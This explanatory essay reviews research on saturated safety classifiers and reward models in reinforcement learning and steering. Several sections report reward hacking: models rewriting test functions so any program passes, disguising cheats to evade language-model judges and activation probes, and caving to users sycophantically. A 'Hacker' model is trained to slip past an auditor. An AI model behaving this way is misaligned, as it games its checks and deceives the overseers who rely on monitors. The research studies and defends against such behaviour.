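| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge, corrected | 75.5% | 14.1% |
| Decision model, corrected | 76.8% | 7.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The decision model's reward worked as well as the answer key and stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so its calibration held for this short run. The decision model's ECE was half the ordinary judge's, but its lead over that judge was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no run with an uncorrected judge, so it can't show how much calibration contributed.

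One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. In these groups, both judges gave the policy almost no usable signal.

The calibration didn't carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. They recommend refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to such problems. The ordinary judge's calibration transferred less well. The correction fitted on maths raised its ECE in all four other domains they tested, and its ECE on a set of instruction-following tasks rose from 19.9% to 30.0%.

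### Two separate remedies for image guidance

Javid and colleagues proposed two kinds of remedy for classifier guidance that fades during denoising. The first changes the classifier. They fine-tuned an image classifier for 12,000 steps with an added loss that they call Smooth ECE:

average of √((p − a)² + β)

Here p is the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, a is 1 if that label is correct and 0 if not, and β is a tiny constant that keeps the formula differentiable. On 10,000 generated images, the FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94, or about 3%. The images matched their classes slightly better but were slightly less varied.

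It is doubtful that better calibration caused this gain. The real ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy, whereas this loss compares each prediction with 0 or 1. If nine of ten similar predictions are right, the calibrated confidence of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.18, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.1. The loss therefore favours overconfidence when predictions are usually right. It does lower the confidence of predictions that the classifier can identify as probably wrong, and that may have helped. Javid and colleagues did not report the classifier's ECE before and after fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues' experiment with Softplus activations is better evidence of a link, because calibration error and FID fell together.

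The second remedy leaves the classifier alone and changes what the guidance maximizes:

log p(y | x) − α · D(q, p)

The divergence D measures how far the classifier's distribution p is from a target distribution q. The target spreads 90% of the probability evenly over all labels and adds the remaining 10% to the wanted label y. As the classifier's probability for y approaches 1, the gradient of the first term vanishes. But p is then far from q, so the second term still has a gradient.

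The best version used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and reached an FID of 2.13 on 50,000 images, compared with 2.19 for Ma and colleagues' guidance with the same classifier. With a smaller classifier, the FID improved from 2.37 to 2.27. FID depends on the number of images, so the 2.13 can't be compared with the 5.94 from the first remedy. The gain was also sensitive to α. The FID was 2.17 at an α of 0.08, 2.13 at 0.09 and 2.16 at 0.10.

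This gradient would need care in a safety system because it points away from certainty. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", the same target q gives "safe" a probability of 0.55. If D is the KL divergence from q to p and α is 0.1, the slope of the objective with respect to the logit is

(1 − p) + 0.1 · (0.55 − p)

which is zero at a score of about 0.96. An image that scored as safer than that would be pushed back towards "unsafe". For a picture of a dog, slightly less certainty costs little and may add variety, but a developer who wanted safe images would have to choose a different target.

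### Success classifiers for robots

Robotics researchers had a similar problem when they used classifiers as rewards. Instead of writing a reward function, a developer can collect examples of success, such as states where a door is open, and train a classifier to distinguish them from the states the robot reaches. The classifier's probability of success then becomes the reward. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed how this goes wrong in a simulated maze.

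A classifier trained to convergence drew a sharp boundary between the success examples and everything else. The robot started far from the goal, so every state it visited scored close to 0, and the reward was about the same whether it moved in the right direction or the wrong one. Weight decay and early stopping gave a smoother but misleading reward that did not identify the goal accurately. In a maze, such a reward can lead a robot to a spot that is close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

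Their alternative was a classifier that stays uncertain about unfamiliar states. It uses conditional normalized maximum likelihood, or CNML, which tests how easily the data could accommodate either label. For a state s, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it now gives to success at s.
2. Add s to the original data with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and record the probability p₀ that it now gives to failure at s.
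3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s resembles many known failures, the classifier can't easily fit a success label to it, so p₁ is small and the reward is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are high and the reward is about one half.

The formula becomes exact when the classifier has a separate adjustable probability for every state. Suppose a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the robot's own states, which count as failures. After adding a success, the best-fitting probability of success is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After adding a failure, the best-fitting probability of failure is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Normalizing gives

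reward = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

A state that is new to both sets has a reward of 1/2. If it is not a known success, its reward falls to 1/10 after eight visits and to 1/100 after 98, so the robot has a reason to try something else. A neural network also generalizes between similar states, which raises the reward for states that resemble the success examples.

Retraining a network twice for every state took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or more than four hours per round of training. Li and colleagues used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single update comes close to the retrained classifier. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state and 39 to 74 seconds per round.

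The researchers tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand repositioning an object. MURAL learned faster than an earlier method that used a standard success classifier, and often reached a higher success rate. Seeking new states does not fully explain these results. Performance was poor when the researchers used the uncertainty only as a bonus for novelty, and in one maze the full method solved the task after visiting only about 70% of the states.

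### Should a safety reward favour the unfamiliar?

The robots began with failures, so a reward of 0.5 for something new was an improvement. In safety training, the same reward would encourage unfamiliar replies if the policy mostly produces harmful ones, but discourage them if it mostly produces safe ones. Suppose a CNML classifier scores familiar harmful replies near 0, familiar safe ones near 1 and unfamiliar ones at 0.5. In a group of eight replies with one unfamiliar one, GRPO gives the unfamiliar reply an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven are harmful and −2.65 if they are safe.

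Experimenting during training does no direct harm if no user sees the outputs, but an unfamiliar kind of harmful reply earns half the full reward while it stays unfamiliar to the classifier. In MURAL, the bonus for unfamiliar states fades because the method labels every state the robot visits as a failure. A developer couldn't label every reply as harmful, because most would be safe. People or a reliable judge would have to label the new replies before the policy learned to favour the harmful ones.

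Li and colleagues also built a maze with success examples on the left and further rewards, not included in the examples, on the right. MURAL led the robot to the hidden rewards, while the standard classifier led it only to the known ones. This kind of exploration is useful for robots but could be a safety problem in language models. A model might find better answers than its developer had thought of, but it might also find harmful replies that the guard model's training data never covered.

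CNML could distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar replies that temperature scaling scores the same. At a temperature of 4, two replies with a logit of 8 both score 0.88, even if one is an ordinary refusal and the other is unlike anything in the training data. A cautious developer could reverse MURAL's use of uncertainty and penalize unfamiliar replies. This would make the policy less likely to exploit the guard model's errors on such replies, but also less likely to discover good new answers.

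It is unclear whether the method would work with a large guard model. The robot tasks had compact inputs, such as the positions of an arm and a ball, and fairly small networks. A model with billions of weights can memorize almost any label for a single text. If it were fully retrained, p₁ and p₀ would both be close to 1 for nearly every new reply, and all the rewards would be about one half, which is as flat as a saturated score.

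Uncertainty can also be used to select outputs for human review. *Safety-Flag* set aside the half of the items on which each moderator was least confident. The error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling doesn't affect these figures because it keeps the items in the same order of confidence. This kind of review would also miss the harmful reply about paracetamol, because the guard model passes it with more than 99.9% confidence.

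## What else can be done when the classifier's signal runs out?

A developer can also leave the classifier's score as it is and change the training or steering around it. How much this helps depends on what went wrong. The policy may get no signal because all its outputs score the same, the objective may leave out something the developer wants, or the classifier may be wrong about some outputs. A fix for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

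### Choosing the prompts

Groups with identical rewards give GRPO no training signal, so the simplest response is to leave them out. Before training, the Qwen team filtered out prompts that produced such groups. A developer can also drop these groups during training, after scoring them, or draw new prompts until the batch contains enough groups with mixed rewards.

Dropping a uniform group saves the computation of an update, but the policy has already written the replies and the classifier has scored them. Drawing replacements means writing and scoring more replies. At a pass rate of 99%, filling a batch with 32 mixed groups of eight takes about 3,300 replies, and at 99.9% it takes about 32,000. Choosing prompts concentrates the remaining signal, but if the classifier gives every reply the same score, there are no mixed groups to find.

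Discarding groups whose responses all get the same score, then resampling until the batch is full, can concentrate the classifier's mistakes. If the policy is already perfectly safe, every group left in the batch contains a false alarm. Discarding the uniform groups also removes their KL penalty, so nothing in the objective discourages the policy from drifting on those prompts.

Probability scores are rarely exactly equal, so the developer has to set a minimum spread instead. The scores of the four replies about paracetamol have a standard deviation of about 0.00016, so a minimum of 0.01 would exclude them. This would stop GRPO from turning their tiny differences into full-sized updates in favour of refusing, but it would also leave the dangerous reply uncorrected.

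Easier prompts can reduce reward hacking, which is separate from restoring a missing signal. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it redefine the function that ran the tests, so that any program passed. On problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, every run learned to cheat. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs did. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the cheating.

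GRPO's normalization may be part of the reason. If one reply in a group of 16 cheats and three others solve the problem honestly, all four get an advantage of about +1.7. With eight honest solutions instead of three, the cheat gets only +0.9. Safety training might benefit similarly from prompts that the policy can already answer both safely and helpfully, because a refusal would then not be the only reply that reliably passes.

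### Rewards with more levels

A graded reward can distinguish outputs that receive the same pass-or-fail verdict. It can also correct an incomplete objective if the grades measure something the verdict doesn't, as the helpfulness score did in the Qwen team's hybrid reward.

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about heart problems. Each question had a rubric, and a judge model checked each criterion separately. A reward given only for meeting every criterion would be very sparse. If a reply has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, it meets them all only 1.8% of the time. About nine in ten groups of six replies, the group size used in this study, would then contain no reply that earned the reward.

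The team compared four graded rewards. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2% |
| Share of criteria met, with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| One overall rating of the reply | 41.2% |
| Hybrid of criterion verdicts | 49.8% |
| Criterion verdicts with a bonus for long rubrics | 50.2% |

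All the trained models also had supervised fine-tuning, so the differences between the rewards are better evidence than the gains over the starting model. The first two rewards were already graded but helped much less than the other two, so having more levels was not enough.

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that meeting 17 of 18 criteria achieves more than meeting five of five, and that a larger reward for it produces a larger update. But all the replies in a group share the same question and rubric, and GRPO divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. A bonus that multiplied all those rewards by the same factor would therefore cancel out. If the bonus helped, it must have done so by changing the relative gaps between the rewards.

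A clinician then reviewed 56 of the best model's answers and considered 61% of them acceptable. The clinician rated only one unsafe outright, but eight carried a risk of serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further advice. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information about the patient. A rubric can reward asking for this information only if it lists doing so as a criterion.

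### Grades of failure and grades of success

Extra levels help only if they separate the outputs that the policy currently produces. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied this in unlearning, which means training a model to forget a particular subject, such as Stephen King. For each subject they made a list of forbidden terms and compared three kinds of reward:

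- The binary reward is 1 if a reply contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise.
- The exponential reward is e^(−n/τ), where n is the number of times forbidden terms appear and τ controls how quickly the reward falls.
- The PageRank reward starts at 1 and loses an amount for each forbidden term present, with larger deductions for terms closely related to the subject. The weights come from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks items in a network by their links.

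They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 20 subjects. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer the model still reproduced after 1,500 steps, so lower is better. The last row uses the best of several versions of the PageRank weights.

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
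| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

The exponential reward ended slightly behind the binary one. The PageRank reward ended slightly ahead, but the gap was small compared with the variation between subjects. Its clearer advantage was speed, since it reached in 500 steps a level of forgetting that took the binary reward 1,500 steps.

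Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that graded rewards also keep their spread late in training, when most replies are clean. This is less useful under GRPO than it sounds. If only one reply in a group contains a forbidden term, binary and exponential rewards give the same advantages after normalization, and if none does, both give zero.

These rewards therefore add information mainly about failures, which helps at the start of training, when nearly every reply contains a forbidden term. When a policy's replies all pass a guard model, the reward has to distinguish better passing replies from worse ones, which counting violations can't do. A medical rubric can, because two safe answers may meet different numbers of criteria.

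### When one reward levels off before another

A second reward can still distinguish between outputs after a safety score has levelled off, but it may then dominate training. This happened in Kim and Kumar's experiments, which rewarded safe final answers and also harmful reasoning, with the reward for reasoning capped at 0.3. Kim and Kumar hoped that a model would get better at recognizing harmless requests if it explored the harmful reading of a request before answering.

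At first, they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, which they call a dense outcome reward. Once answer safety levelled off, the outputs differed mainly in their reasoning, so training kept making the reasoning more harmful.

Kim and Kumar then tried excluding every output whose answer already had the maximum safety score. This removed the difference in speed but also changed what the model learned. Harmful reasoning now decreased, although the reward still favoured it. In the starting model, safe answers usually followed safe reasoning, so training on the less safe answers improved both together.

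The method that worked applied each reward only to its own part of the output. The advantage for reasoning tokens was based on the reasoning reward, and the advantage for answer tokens was based on the answer reward. This version scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for the answer reward alone. Each figure comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

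The separate rewards also helped when the researchers replaced the beginning of the model's reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, the final answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for training on the answer reward alone. The same moderation service supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the scores would not reveal harmful content that the service misses. The method also makes the reasoning more harmful, which would be a problem in a product that shows the reasoning to users.

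### Writing new penalties during training

If the classifier or reward model is wrong, more levels of the same score won't help, so another approach is to correct the reward as the policy finds its weaknesses. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, along with their scores and whether training is reinforcing or discouraging them. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every output against the list, and the reward becomes

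reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties triggered

The method removes a penalty from the list when it no longer applies to any output in a step. The large model runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. The benchmarks in the table are separate from the reward models. The reward scores are averages from the last quarter of training.

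| Training | Reward model's score | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize produced lower reward model scores but better benchmark results. Its best checkpoints were also better, so it did more than prevent a late collapse. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither is harmful in a single reply, so a reward model that scores replies one at a time can miss the repetition.

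Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model itself by retraining it on the original 30,000 pairs of replies plus about 15,000 pairs that showed the discovered habits. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained on it hacked it again, mostly in new ways. This favours continuing to update the penalties over a single round of retraining.

Penalties can restore differences between outputs with saturated scores. If four replies all score 0.9995 and one triggers a penalty of 0.5, their scores are no longer identical. But Dynalize focuses on outputs with positive advantages, and in a saturated group the signs of the advantages may be mostly noise. It also requires evidence of a habit in the replies to at least two prompts, so a single false claim about cold remedies would not qualify, however dangerous.

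### Auditing the classifier's internal representation

A reward model's last layer reduces thousands of internal values to one number, so two outputs with the same score can differ in those values. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second classifier, the Auditor, to use those values.

They first train a language model called the Hacker to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from replies that people preferred, and the two models train against each other. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with the reward

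R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the reply is genuine, and γ controls how strongly doubt reduces the reward.

To test whether the Auditor added anything, the team collected 500 genuine replies and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model's scores were nearly equal, averaging 0.91 for the genuine replies and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal values, separated the two groups, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, a reply with the genuine group's average scores would keep a reward of about 0.72, while one with the exploits' averages would keep about 0.04.

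The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing programming tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model only | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
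| Reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

As in the Dynalize experiments, retraining the reward model worked less well than judging outputs during training. Even with the Auditor, there was much more gaming than before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also transferred poorly between programming and the other tasks, so a developer would need examples of the kinds of hacking that matter.

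Applying the method to a guard model would require access to the model's internal values, which rules out a commercial service that returns only a score. The method also needs a reward that is never negative, such as a probability of safety. If the reward were a logit and a suspicious reply received −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise the reward from −2 to −0.08.

### Learning to satisfy the new judge

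A policy can learn to exploit any model that supplies part of its reward. Wong and colleagues tested this on the programming task with two kinds of monitor, a large language model that read each answer and a probe that read the policy's activations. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when a monitor detected cheating. With either monitor, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs.

The policies had learned to disguise their cheating. Among the cheating answers, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the language-model judge, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. These tricks reduced the training judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. Policies trained against the probe first used cheats that the probe already missed, then shifted their internal representations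 to avoid detection.

To separate accuracy from exploitability, the researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes. These monitors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, so accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how a monitor will hold up unless we also know whether its errors follow a pattern. More capable judges kept more of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly before it.

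The form of the penalty also mattered. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for outputs above a threshold, and screening, which leaves flagged outputs out of the update. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but were more likely to teach evasion. With a proportional penalty weighted at twice the reward for correct code, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. A proportional penalty is lower for the less suspicious of two cheats, so the fine-grained feedback that helps a policy become safer can also help it evade the monitor.

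Screening gives the policy the least information about the monitor. Screening with the probe completely prevented the shift in internal representations, though some runs still used cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the language-model judge brought no benefit.

The researchers then combined their best choices, including lower detection thresholds, easier problems, a stronger judge, and screening for probes. In a medical chat task, where the policy could gain by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the policy could gain by inventing facts, hacking fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during training, and no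 choice of penalty can correct for harm that a monitor doesn't detect.

This also limits what the Dynalize and Auditor results show. In Dynalize, the model that applied the penalties also measured how common the penalized habits were at the end, so the separate benchmarks are stronger evidence. The Auditor trained against a model that tried to evade it, but the Auditor was then frozen, and a longer run might uncover new weaknesses in it.

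### Filtering one token at a time

A developer can also use the classifier only to set a limit, instead of maximizing safety. Boundary Guidance trains the generator to work well with a classifier that filters its output, while other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and intervene during generation.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens. Its classifier estimates V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe given what the model has written so far. For each token, the method samples several candidates from the model and accepts the first one for which V is at least c, a threshold the developer chooses. If none qualifies, it takes the candidate with the highest V.

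This requires no gradient, and as with any filter, saturation above the threshold does no harm. Errors matter only if they move a token across the threshold or if all the candidates fail and the method has to rank them.

If V is exact, the filter can't make replies less safe on average, and there is a limit on how often it interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway. When every prompt has the same probability p of a safe reply, the share of safe replies affected is at most

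c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

When p is 0.95, this is about 2% for a threshold of 0.3 and 21% for 0.8. A real classifier only estimates V, so the researchers choose the threshold using safe replies kept out of training.

The share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on a second, and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. The settings behind these figures allowed the filter to alter between 45% and 85% of replies that would have been safe anyway, although an alteration may affect only a few words. The method still performed well when the researchers added random noise to V. In 14 of 15 comparisons, it beat a method that reweights every token by its estimated safety. However, the same language model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so neither step would reveal harm that the model overlooks.

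### Correcting the hidden state

BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Barrier Steering*, changes the model's hidden state instead of rejecting tokens. Small neural networks learn a safety score b(h) for the hidden state h, with positive values for safe states and negative ones for unsafe states. At each token, the method checks the score and intervenes only if it falls below the limit. It then chooses the change u in the hidden state that is closest to the model's own change and satisfies

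∇b · u + α · b ≥ 0

where α sets how quickly an unsafe state must move back towards safety. Suppose b is −1 and α is 0.5. The score must then rise by at least 0.5. If the model's own change would lower it by 0.3, the correction has to make up 0.8. With a gradient of length 2, this means moving the state 0.4 units in the gradient's direction.

BarrierSteer still depends on the classifier's gradient, but it avoids the usual cause of saturation because its score has no sigmoid and is trained with a hinge loss, which doesn't favour ever larger scores. A flat score inside the safe region is harmless because no correction is needed there. In the unsafe region, a very small gradient would produce a very large correction, since the method divides by the gradient's length.

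The table shows the share of successful attacks before and after adding BarrierSteer, and the share of harmless but alarming prompts that the model refused. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that defeat the defended model.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
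| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The training data included the nine standard attacks, though with different harmful requests, so the adaptive attack is the harder test. BarrierSteer mostly preserved general abilities, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on school maths fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so BarrierSteer's particular corrections may not be the cause. With a stronger setting of α, Qwen2-1.5B resisted nearly all adaptive attacks but refused 77% of the harmless prompts.

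These experiments also give some of the best evidence that a safety classifier's gradient can point in a useful direction. Tran and colleagues kept the same classifier to decide when to intervene but replaced its gradient with a fixed direction, which reduced successful attacks much less than using the gradient did. The gradient-based corrections add only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for a safe state step by step.

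BarrierSteer and value-filtered decoding avoid one kind of reward hacking because they don't reward the model for moving further into the safe region. Helpfulness still depends on the original model, and the limit is only as accurate as the labels used to train the classifier. If a developer trained either classifier on labels from the guard model in the paracetamol example, the dangerous reply and the unfinished text leading up to it would both count as safe, so neither method would learn to intervene.
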